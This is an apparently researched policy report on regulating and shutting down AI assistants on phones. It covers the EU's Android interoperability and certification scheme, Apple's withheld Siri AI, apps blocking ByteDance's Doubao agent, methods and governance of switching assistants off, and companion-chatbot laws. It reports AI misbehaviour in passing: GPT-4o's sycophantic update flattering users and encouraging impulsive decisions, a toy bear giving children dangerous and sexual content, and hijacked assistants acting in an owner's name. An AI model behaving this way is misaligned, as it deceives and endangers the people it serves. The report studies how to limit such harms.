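| Wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Central access to apps' data | Search data that other apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
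| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured commands | Carry out tasks that other apps offer | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change the phone's settings | Yes |
| Built-in on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| The assistant's own on-device models | Run with the same access to hardware as Google's models | No |
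| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Commentators count the features differently. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition-law blog, finds that 12 of the 13 features in the Commission's April draft survived, all except proactive suggestions. However, the Commission's explanation includes those suggestions under context-aware intelligence.

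Google can't limit these features to the phone's default assistant or hide them behind extra settings. The features must also work on Android phones from other makers, such as Samsung and Xiaomi, and Google, not the phone maker, is responsible for ensuring that they do. Structured commands must work with several of Google's own apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages. If Google later improves one of the 11 features for Gemini, rivals must get the improvement at the same time.

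Surprisingly, ambient data isn't among the five restricted features, even though a live feed from the microphone and camera can reveal more than almost any single app. Rivals will get this data under the same rules on consent and awareness as Google's services. The DMA also lets Google take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system. But a user who carelessly agrees could give a dishonest, uncertified assistant a great deal of private information.

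### How certification will work

Google's developer verification checks only who made an app. Certification is meant to examine the assistant and the company behind it. According to Wolters Kluwer, the eligibility criteria include:

- "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let the assistant interpret what a user wants and act on it by itself
- being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include prompt injection
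- a developer that keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and has procedures for testing its assistant's resilience.

The conditions must be objective and apply equally to everyone, and Google can't add commercial ones. Independent organizations will certify assistants alongside Google, but Google approves those organizations, can revoke an assistant's certification and chooses the body that hears appeals.

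Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices can cause serious and immediate harm to users. Suspension is more precise than delisting because the assistant could no longer order groceries or search other apps' data, but people could still ask it questions.

The European Commission set these dates:

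1. By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms for certification and consults other companies and the Commission.
2. By 1 May 2027, it publishes the final terms. It must accept applications from that day and finish each assessment within four weeks of receiving it.
3. By 1 August 2027 at the latest, the features become available in Android 18.
4. By 1 August 2028 at the latest, Android 19 lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

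A developer that applies on 1 May should therefore have an answer by 29 May, about two months before the main deadline. Four weeks is short for testing software that can behave differently each time it runs. The developer could also replace the underlying model the day after certification, as it can after an app store's review. Suspension would help if someone noticed a problem, but regular retesting would be more likely to find one before it hurt anybody.

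The criteria that Wolters Kluwer quotes cover competence, security and the developer's procedures, so an assistant could meet all of them and still encourage a teenager's romantic attachment to it.

### Should Google certify its competitors?

The Commission wants to act before Gemini becomes dominant on phones. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) compares Gemini's position with the rise of Google Search. Google paid phone makers, carriers, browser makers and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, and American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to restore competition, largely without success. She argues that most people use one phone, so a rival assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them. With fewer users, its developer also learns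 less about how to improve it.

ChatGPT has gained more than a billion users without Gemini's access to Android, so people evidently don't need an integrated assistant to get answers. They may care much more about integration when they want an assistant to book a taxi. ChatGPT could have the better model and still lose to Gemini on such tasks because it can't open the taxi app.

Google replies that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help vet them. Samsung's choice of Perplexity for the Galaxy S26 is an example. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* says the ruling gives outside apps powerful permissions "without these safeguards". But relying on phone makers for vetting means an assistant needs a deal with each one, which a small European company might never get. Google's statement also doesn't discuss certification,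 which gives Google a large part in vetting assistants for five of the features.

In its response to the consultation on the April draft, which did not yet include certification, Apple (2026) argued that the draft relied almost entirely on user consent, and that people can't realistically keep track of several apps with overlapping permissions to watch, listen and act. It described the operating system as the only layer that can enforce safeguards across the whole device. This argument is strongest for actions, because a phone can require confirmation of a payment no matter which assistant requested it. Apple also made the broader claim that operating system vendors have the right incentives to protect users, but it left out their incentive to protect their own assistants.

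Apple also complained that the draft offered no way to stop a company with a record of ignoring safety from using Google's on-device models. The final decision doesn't include those models among the restricted features. But Google already makes them available to other developers, so the decision mainly guarantees equal treatment.

In its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), the American technology think tank ITIF objects that the Commission is using Android's designation as an operating system under the DMA to shape a separate market for AI services. The decision is binding but can be challenged in court. If a court agreed with ITIF, it wouldn't need to consider whether the scheme is secure.

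A Wolters Kluwer post argues that the final version concedes too much to Google. The five restricted features are close to the ones a rival needs most, because they let it understand a user's situation and act on it. A regulator can test whether a rival has the same technical access as Gemini, but would find it much harder to test whether Google was right to find an assistant inadequately "hardened". Google also gathers the evidence for a suspension, and the decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence has to be. The post cites false alarms from Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, as a reason for concern.

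Outsiders will also see less of how Google carries out the decision. The draft would have required Google to supply a non-confidential version of every progress report for publication. The final decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, and for other reports if the Commission asks. A company that thinks Google is stalling will therefore have less evidence to support a complaint.

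### The stricter decision on Apple

The Commission gave Apple less discretion in March 2025. Its decision covered nine iOS features that let other companies' devices work with an iPhone, such as showing notifications on a smartwatch, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission held that a company in Apple's position can't decide which competitors benefit. It reasoned that trust is a "subjective assessment" that nobody else can verify, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer. It also noted that EU legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access, but had accepted only system integrity.

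Some of Google's new criteria come close to a test of whether Google trusts a developer. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers assistants that act inside other apps riskier than connected devices. That would be reasonable, since a hijacked assistant could send messages and spend money in its owner's name, while a faulty smartwatch usually can't. The extra risk justifies testing assistants, but Google doesn't have to control the tests.

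*The DMA Compliance Trap* (April 2026), a briefing from the European think tank network EPICENTER, proposed giving every assistant ordinary access to apps. Deep access to the system would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That would leave Google less room to write rules that suit Gemini. But a general security certificate might not show whether an assistant does what its user meant, so someone would still have to design tests for that.

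Outside certifiers could make Google's scheme fairer without replacing it. They could test Gemini in the same way as its rivals and publish the results, along with the number of assistants that Google rejects or suspends. If Gemini failed a test that Google had used to exclude a competitor, the Commission would have much better evidence than it could get by arguing over the meaning of "adequately". To fine Google, the Commission would need to bring a separate case for breaking the DMA.

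### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

Apple responded to the same law by withholding its assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (8 June 2026) announced that the new Siri wouldn't come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27. People there can use it on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset, but not on an Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI.

Apple says that if it launched Siri AI on European iPhones, the DMA would require it to give any other assistant direct access to private data and control over installed apps. Siri AI indexes a user's communications and other data to find things on request. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, told the French site Numerama that an outside company with similar access could read every message and delete photos without the user's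 knowledge.

Apple proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent. A rival assistant would send the user's request to Apple's agent, which would carry out the permitted steps while checking for malicious or accidental harm. The rival wouldn't get direct access to the data or the apps. Putting every action through one checkpoint is attractive for safety, but it would also make rivals depend on Apple's software to interpret and fulfil their requests, and could show Apple how people use competing assistants.

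Apple planned to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described the proposal as a request for an exemption of at least 18 months, during which no other assistant would have an equal chance with iPhone users. Apple emphasizes instead that the same plan would eventually give rivals access. Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026) reports that the Commission also denied that the DMA was blocking Siri AI and attributed the delay to Apple.

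Pixel Envy finds Apple's safety argument less convincing because Siri AI is available on the Mac, where other companies' software has long had much wider access. The Commission hasn't designated the Mac's operating system under the DMA, so Apple doesn't have to share Siri's access there. This legal difference explains Apple's decision at least as well as the technical one, though Apple could answer that it has always protected iPhones more strictly.

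Others doubt that the DMA is the real reason. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls the DMA a pretext, arguing that Apple could have launched a reduced version and probably hadn't finished the product. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) reports Bloomberg's view that Apple hoped frustrated customers would turn against the regulator. Neither explanation rules out a genuine security concern.

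Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed the dispute on 30 June in a call described as "constructive" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). iOS 27 still came out on 14 September without Siri AI for European iPhones. In October, Bloomberg expected no launch before 2027 and possibly a much longer wait. Aymeric calculates that spring 2027 is the best case, based on the five months Europeans waited for the first Apple Intelligence features. In early November, mobiFlip described the outlook as "optimistic", but Siri AI was still missing.

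Apple has been more accommodating in China than in the EU. In *Apple's first AI features reach China in December, after a two-year wait*, Constantin (2026) reports that Apple agreed to several concessions, including a filter on model updates that the government can approve. China's condition concerns what Apple's models may do and, unlike the EU's, doesn't involve giving competitors the same access. That may be part of the reason Apple accepted it.

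### When apps refuse: the Doubao phone

Even an assistant with full access to the operating system can't count on using other companies' apps. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. ZTE built the assistant into the phone's system software and gave it permission to simulate taps in other apps, which ordinary apps can't get. With the owner's consent, it could compare prices across shopping apps or reply to messages.

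Within days, owners reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, was logging them out or warning them about unusual activity. Alipay, the shopping app Taobao and several banking apps also interfered with the assistant or blocked it. ByteDance switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat, then restricted its use in banking and payment apps, some games, and apps that reward users for activity.

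The app developers didn't need control of the phone to do this. An app can look for signs that software is pressing its buttons, and its servers can refuse the request or lock the account. Tencent, which owns WeChat, indicated that the assistant may have triggered existing security checks. That is plausible, since criminals also use automated tapping to take over accounts and send spam. These companies also had commercial reasons to object. If an assistant compares prices and places the order, its user may never see Taobao's advertisements or recommendations.

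European app developers could also try to block assistants that Google certifies. The Commission's decision binds Google, and it explicitly lets developers choose which tasks they offer through structured commands. For screen automation, the Commission's explanation mentions the user's consent but not the app developer's. A supermarket could still try to detect an assistant it disliked and block its orders.

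This veto can make assistants safer, because the app's developer often understands the consequences of an action better than Apple, Google or the assistant's maker does. A bank could let an assistant check a balance but require the customer's fingerprint in the bank's own app before any money leaves the account. That would stop a hijacked assistant from emptying the account, even if Google had certified the assistant and its maker had missed the attack.

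## Turning an assistant off

A bank that blocks an assistant protects its own customers, but the assistant keeps working in every other app. To stop the assistant itself, someone has to act through one of the companies that supply it or through the network that carries its traffic. The eight main ways to do this are listed roughly from narrowest to broadest. The times are measured from when a company decides to act, and that decision often takes longer to reach than to carry out.

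| Method | Who can do it | How fast | What keeps running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one feature | App developer or model provider; operating system vendor for a system assistant | Hours on a server, longer through a system update | The rest of the assistant | Turn the feature back on, or send another update |
| Roll back a model | Model provider | About a day for GPT-4o | The assistant, on an older model | Release a corrected version |
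| Cut off a customer's access | Model provider | From the customer's next request | The customer's product, if it can use another model | Restore the account |
| Delist the app | App store | Less than a day for ICEBlock | Installed copies and the website | List the app again |
| Revoke installed copies | Operating system vendor | When the phone next checks the app's permission | The website | Restore the permission; users may have to reinstall |
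| Push a system update | Operating system vendor, often with the device maker and carrier on Android | Days to months | Devices that haven't installed it | Send another update |
| Disable the device | Device maker | Weeks through an update, at once if the device needs the maker's servers | Devices that miss the update | Hard if the device can no longer charge or connect |
| Block the network | Carrier or Wi-Fi owner | Hours to days | On-device models, and anyone on another network | Lift the block |

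### Disabling one feature

In late 2024, Apple's AI was summarizing iPhone notifications, and its summaries appeared to come from the news apps themselves. BBC readers received one that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained in December and Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised only to make the AI's role clearer.

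Critics weren't satisfied, and on 16 January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that developers got a test version of the operating system with the feature disabled that day, while other users had to wait for a later release. Willison (2024), a programmer, understood that the summaries came from a model on the phone. That would help explain why Apple used a system update, since it would have had no server on which to correct them.

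Summaries continued for other apps, now in italics. Release notes reproduced by MacTrast said that people who had opted in to news summaries would see them again when Apple restored the feature. AppleInsider reports that news summaries returned in July, with a warning, in a test version of iOS 26. Apple had therefore disabled one category for about six months without taking anything else away from users.

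A feature that runs on a server can end at an exact time. On 4 July 2026, Alibaba's Qianwen and ByteDance's Doubao told users that they would no longer be able to create or chat with custom AI characters from 15 July, the day new Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). The general assistants stayed available, but users attached to a character had 11 days' notice that they would lose it. Fortune (2026) reports that Tencent was also closing companion services.

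### Rolling back a model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed the update:

1. It watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving.
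2. Late that night, it changed the model's hidden instructions, which reduced much of the problem quickly.
3. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults along the way.

Nobody had to install anything. Quickly changing the instructions first also gave OpenAI time to do the slower rollback carefully, a sensible order for any provider that can do both.

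OpenAI had missed the problem before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. A provider that can roll back a model in a day may still take much longer to notice that it should, especially when users enjoy the fault.

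A rollback also needs a safe version to return to. In January 2026, after news that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o altogether, Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group that had sued the company, argued that the model had been dangerous from the start. Its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) alleges that the model encouraged young people to harm themselves and pushed adults to lose touch with reality. If these allegations are true, the April rollback removed the worst version of a model that OpenAI should have withdrawn completely.

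### Cutting off a toymaker

Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on GPT-4o by default. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models within about a week, and FoloToy stopped selling all its toys, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*.

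Stopping sales doesn't turn off the bears that families already own. FoloToy's web portal let customers choose which company's model ran the toy. PIRG had also tested Kumma with a model from the French company Mistral, and the toy gave tips on where to find knives and pills. A family that lost access to OpenAI's model could in principle switch to one that was no safer.

FoloToy resumed sales before the end of the month, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* found that the choices in the portal included OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models, though neither company would confirm that OpenAI had restored access. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis found that FoloToy's site instead listed Coze, a ByteDance service, as the toy's AI.

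In a follow-up report, which Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* dates to March 2026, PIRG found that FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told the group that FoloToy remained cut off. FoloToy may have been advertising the model falsely, or it may have opened another account under a different name.

A second account would have been easy to get. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG signed up as a developer with five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the group planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

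OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it uses classifiers to help protect minors. The classifiers could catch a sexual conversation from any account, so a banned customer's return isn't necessarily harmful. But a provider that wants a suspension to last has to know who its customers are, and asking about children's products at sign-up would be an easy first step.

Apple delisted ICEBlock and used revocation against iTorrent. Neither measure depends on the model provider, and nor does Google's narrower power under the European decision to suspend an assistant's access to sensitive features.

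### Samsung's update to disable a phone

The best-documented attempt to switch off phones remotely involved Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, which went on sale in August 2016. Some of its batteries soon caught fire, and Samsung recalled 2.5 million phones on 2 September. Some replacements also caught fire, and the company abandoned the model on 11 October.

By 9 December, 93% of American owners had returned their Galaxy Note 7 phones. Pressman (2016), in *Here's How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices*, reports that Samsung announced an update that would stop the remaining phones from charging or working as mobile devices. Samsung would begin distributing the update on 19 December and take up to 30 days, according to eWeek's *Samsung Galaxy Note7 Software Update to Disable Charging Entirely*.

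Samsung needed the mobile carriers to deliver the update. Android Authority reported that T-Mobile scheduled it for 27 December, AT&T for 5 January and Sprint for 8 January. Verizon, the largest American carrier, refused, arguing that the update could leave people who had no other phone unable to reach their families or emergency services.

Verizon reversed its decision on 15 December but delayed the update until 5 January so that customers could call for help during the holidays (Verizon, 2016). Samsung's concern about fires and Verizon's concern about emergency calls were both justified. The three-week delay gave people time to get another phone but left a fire hazard in their homes.

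Verizon released its battery-killing update for the Galaxy Note 7 on 5 January, according to Android Authority's *Verizon to roll out Galaxy Note 7 battery killing update after all* (2017). *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won’t Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2017) reports that thousands of customers were still using the phone twelve days later. 9to5Google thought most of them were probably keeping it deliberately, since people with technical skills can easily avoid an update.

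Verizon then planned to use its network to redirect every outgoing call from a Note 7 to customer service, except calls to 911. The exception dealt with the objection Verizon had raised in December, and owners couldn't avoid the redirection by refusing an update. They could presumably still use Wi-Fi.

No company has had a comparable reason to disable phones because of an AI assistant. Disabling phones would be a crude way to stop a chatbot, because owners would lose every other app and could still open the same chatbot on a laptop. It would also be hard to undo, because a phone that can't charge or connect can't easily download a fix.

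### When the company closes its servers

Humane's AI Pin, a small assistant worn on clothing, cost at least $700 plus $24 a month. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of Humane's business for $116 million, and Humane gave owners about ten days' notice that the Pins would stop connecting to its servers on February 28 (quoted in Gruber, 2025). Calls, messages and AI answers would end, and Humane would delete customers' data at the same time. Only a few functions, such as checking the battery level, would still work.

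Only owners whose Pins had shipped since 15 November could get a refund. The closure affected few people, since Humane had sold around 10,000 Pins by the previous August, according to Wareable. The shutdown was nearly complete, and it happened because the product had failed commercially, not because anyone had found it dangerous.

Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged 5 to 10, made by the American company Embodied. It held open-ended conversations using a language model on a server. When an investor withdrew in late 2024, Embodied announced that it would close. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes videos of children crying as their parents explained that Moxie would stop talking to them.

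Embodied did more for its customers than Humane did. It released OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run the robot without the company's servers. But Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned that every robot first needed a final update and that the servers would close by 30 January 2025. If a family missed the message and didn't update in time, their robot would no longer be able to talk.

OpenMoxie also changed who was responsible for the robot's safety. Embodied promised no further updates or support, so if a Moxie running OpenMoxie began giving a child bad advice, the company would no longer correct it or switch it off. Consumer groups, including EFF, have asked the US Federal Trade Commission to address devices that stop working without their maker's servers. They want companies to guarantee a minimum period of support and to keep products working offline. Both measures would have helped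 Moxie's owners, but a company can't stop an assistant that works without it.

### How many of 100 million devices would still be exposed?

Suppose an assistant on 100 million phones starts giving dangerous advice about medicines. If its model runs on a server, the company can correct it for everyone in about a day, judging by OpenAI's rollback. Offline phones can't reach the faulty model anyway.

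If the model runs on the phones and the company can replace it only through a system update, many phones will keep the faulty version for longer. A simple formula gives the number still exposed after *t* days:

exposed = N × [s + (1 − s) × 2^(−t/h)]

Here N is the number of phones and s is the share that never install the update. The rest install it gradually, and half of them have it after h days. The table compares two sets of assumed values. With prompt updates, 10% of phones never install the update and half of the others install it within 7 days. With slow updates, which are more like those on cheap Android phones, the figures are 30% and 30 days.

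| Time since the fix | Server change | Prompt updates | Slow updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | About 0 | 92 million | 98 million |
| 7 days | 0 | 55 million | 90 million |
| 30 days | 0 | 15 million | 65 million |
| 180 days | 0 | 10 million | 31 million |

Adding up the days that each phone stays exposed measures how long people were at risk, which a count on one day does not. The total is about 50 million phone-days for a server change that spreads evenly over 24 hours. Over 180 days, it is 2.7 billion phone-days with prompt updates and 8.4 billion with slow ones.

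In both cases, about two-thirds of that exposure comes from phones that never install the fix. Halving the number of these phones in the prompt case would reduce the total by 31%, while making everyone else update twice as fast would reduce it by 17%. A company therefore gains more from finding another way to reach those phones than from speeding up updates for people who would have installed them soon anyway.

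The recall of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 suggests how hard it can be to reach the last devices. After three months of warnings, refunds and reports of fires, owners still had 7% of the Note 7s in the US. The same share of 100 million devices would be 7 million. An automatic update takes much less effort from the owner than a recall. But people have less reason to give up an assistant that occasionally gives bad advice than a phone that may catch fire, and some would keep the old version because they prefer it.

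The vendor may be able to act faster. Google can replace Gemini Nano through Google Play without a system update, though the phone still has to download the new model. A company could also design an on-device model to check with a server once a week and stop running if its permission was not renewed. If the phones' renewal dates were spread evenly across the week, 86 million phones would still be exposed after one day and none after seven, except those whose owners had removed the check.

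That design would cover phones that never update, but it would create other problems. Someone who spent ten days without a connection would lose the assistant, and the company would learn roughly when each phone was in use. A fault in the permission server could switch off every phone's assistant within a week. So could the company's bankruptcy, which would leave phone owners with the same problem as Moxie's owners. The check is worth these drawbacks for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but probably not for one that proofreads emails.

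### What a shutdown can cost

People come to depend on assistants for practical help as well as companionship. A blind person may use one to read letters, and a worker may need one to translate a safety notice. If an assistant stops without warning, its users can't prepare, and the company may never hear about the harm.

Turning off a chatbot is most dangerous for someone who is confiding in it during a crisis. A company that withdraws a companion app because it encourages self-harm could cut off a suicidal user in the middle of a conversation. The company should at least leave a working page with a local helpline. If the app isn't immediately dangerous, the company can also give users time to save their conversations and find support.

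Emergency functions need separate treatment. If an update disabled a whole system assistant to remove one faulty function, someone who has fallen might be unable to ask it for an ambulance. Verizon's final plan for the Note 7 is a good model because it restricted ordinary calls but left 911 working. An operating system vendor could keep a simple voice command for emergency calls that doesn't depend on the AI model.

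Companies can also stop something harmless by mistake. OpenAI's tests missed a harmful update in April 2025, and similar tests could mistake a harmless model for a dangerous one. A false alarm does more harm when the stop is broader. A mistaken rollback gives people a slightly older assistant for a few days, while a mistaken revocation could close a small developer's business.

A government might want an assistant shut down for political reasons. A shutdown during an election could do lasting damage even if a court reversed it a week later. ICEBlock's developer could go to court only after Apple had removed the app.

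Criminals or a hostile state could also gain the ability to shut an assistant down by stealing credentials or keys. An attacker with a model provider's administrator account could cut off thousands of customers at once. Stealing the key that a vendor uses to sign system updates would be more dangerous, because phones would accept the attacker's software as genuine. That software could disable an emergency function or spy on the owner while the assistant appeared to work normally.

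A company can reduce the risk that one stolen password or one angry employee causes a broad shutdown by requiring several people to approve it, for example three of five senior employees, each with a separate key. It should keep the tools for restoring the service on separate systems, because an attacker who can stop an assistant will probably try to prevent anyone from restarting it. These precautions take time, which is another reason to use them for revocations and system updates but not for small server changes.

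### Who should approve one?

The case for letting a company act alone is strongest when a stop is narrow and easy to reverse. A model provider's staff shouldn't have to wait for a regulator before changing a model's instructions on a Sunday night and beginning a rollback on Monday, as OpenAI did. Someone who didn't make the decision should review it within a few days.

Cutting off a customer, delisting an app or revoking installed copies can ruin a business, so the developer should get written reasons and an appeal to people outside the team that decided. If children are in immediate danger, the company can act before hearing the appeal. The company should also announce what the developer has to fix and who will check it. OpenAI and FoloToy announced neither, so parents couldn't tell whether Kumma was safer when it returned to the shops.

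Disabling devices or blocking a service across a country's networks should normally need approval from a court or an independent regulator. Both measures affect people who have done nothing wrong, and disabling a phone also removes functions unrelated to the assistant. If lives were at risk, the company or carrier could act first, but the measure should lapse after perhaps 72 hours unless the court or regulator confirmed it. A network block can be lifted by that deadline, but a disabled phone may be impossible to restore in time, so the company should use a reversible measure while it waits for a decision.

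Waiting for approval also leaves phones exposed for longer. If 100 million phones are affected, a week's delay adds 700 million phone-days of exposure. This is a good reason to have a judge or regulator available at short notice, with the technical evidence already prepared, but a weak reason to leave such a broad power with a single company.

A government's shutdown request needs stricter rules than a company's own decision, because the company may comply to avoid retaliation. The government should make the request in writing and cite the law it relies on. The company should publish the request, after a short delay if an investigation requires one. Except in an emergency, the developer should be able to challenge the request before a broad shutdown takes effect.

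### Which assistants can someone stop completely?

A complete stop here means that nobody can use the assistant any more, on any device. People can still switch to another one.

| Form of assistant | Is a complete stop possible? |
|---|---|
| System assistant | Yes for functions that run on a server. On-device functions stop only as phones receive the change, so some phones may keep them indefinitely. |
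| Downloaded app | Yes if the model runs on a server, because the developer can close the service. Delisting alone isn't enough. |
| Website | Yes, if its operator closes it. A network block only makes it harder to reach. |
| Third-party app that rents a model | The app's developer can close the service. The model provider can withdraw its own model, but the app may return with another. |
| Local app running an open-weight model | No. Nobody can recall the copies people already have. |
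| Dedicated gadget or toy | Yes if it needs a server that its maker controls, as the AI Pin did. Software such as OpenMoxie can put it beyond the maker's control. |

Many assistants now use both a model on remote servers and one on the user's device. If Apple closed the servers behind Siri AI, difficult requests would fail, but an iPhone could still answer simpler ones with its own model. A regulator who orders a complete stop therefore has to specify both the service and the on-device model, and should expect them to stop at different times.

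## How governments make each company act

A regulator can order Apple to switch off Siri only if a law gives it that power, and most laws on AI assistants cover only some of the companies involved. Model providers and app developers face laws about what an assistant does. Apple and Google face competition laws with larger fines, but those laws mostly require them to open their systems to rivals rather than make assistants safer. Device makers mainly face product-safety rules, many of them written for physical dangers.

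| Company | Main laws | What a government can order | Largest fine under these laws | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | EU AI Act | Correct a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | xAI restricted Grok under pressure from several governments, but left gaps |
| App developer | US companion laws, EU AI Act, Australian codes | Add safeguards or age checks, or withdraw a banned app | 7% of worldwide revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | Australia's seven most-used "nudify" services withdrew or took steps to comply |
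| App store | DMA, consumer law, Australian codes | Accept rival stores, check ages, correct age ratings | 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for a repeat | Apple and Google removed a chat app after Australia's regulator wrote to them |
| Operating system vendor | DMA, British competition law, Australian codes | Open features to rivals, offer child accounts | 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for a repeat | Apple opened iPhones to rival stores but withheld Siri AI in the EU |
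| Device maker | Product-safety, import and anti-theft laws | Recall a product, stop sales, build in a lock | In the US, $17.15 million for a related series of safety violations | Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 |

### American laws on AI companions

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. That may include a general assistant such as ChatGPT as well as a dedicated companion app. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, describe the main duties. An operator must:

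- tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, if a reasonable person might think it was human
- have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm
- warn that the chatbot may not suit minors
- remind users it knows are minors, every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit content from those minors.

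People whom a violation injures can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 mainly binds the operator, which is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. If a start-up builds a companion on a model rented from OpenAI, the start-up is the operator. The law's duties to minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, which California's age signals will help to establish from January 2027.

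Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation. Newsom objected that this could amount to a total ban for minors. His objection had merit, since almost any chatbot can produce a harmful answer if someone tries hard enough. SB 243 avoids that problem by requiring reasonable measures, but leaves courts to decide what is reasonable.

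Nine more states passed AI companion laws in 2026: Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, Georgia, Connecticut, Colorado and Hawaii. Inside Privacy reports that most require a clear notice to minors that the service isn't human, and that many restrict sexual content. The states also generally require reasonable measures against statements that encourage emotional dependence. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado require operators to offer parental tools for all under-18s. Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa require them for under-13s, and for older children where the risks justify it.

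These newer laws generally cover services designed for companionship. Some of them might therefore not apply to a homework assistant that a teenager treats as a boyfriend, even if it talks to her much as a companion chatbot would.

### Federal pressure on the states

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws, but it has largely left state laws on AI companions alone. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national standard. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The order gave federal agencies until 11 March to act, and only the Justice Department met the deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive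 order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law.

Threats to withhold money have worked faster. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee's bill on the most advanced AI models was gutted after the White House intervened. In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband funding. The administration let states proceed with child-protection rules for companion chatbots.

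Congress could override state laws directly. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably spare SB 243, which regulates how a finished chatbot treats its users. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December, so state companion chatbot laws still apply.

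### The EU AI Act and the nudification ban

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, introduces its duties in stages:

| Applies from | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Document a general-purpose model and summarize its training data; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Model provider |
| 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | The company that supplies the assistant |
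| 2 December 2026 | Ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Mainly the companies that supply or use the AI |
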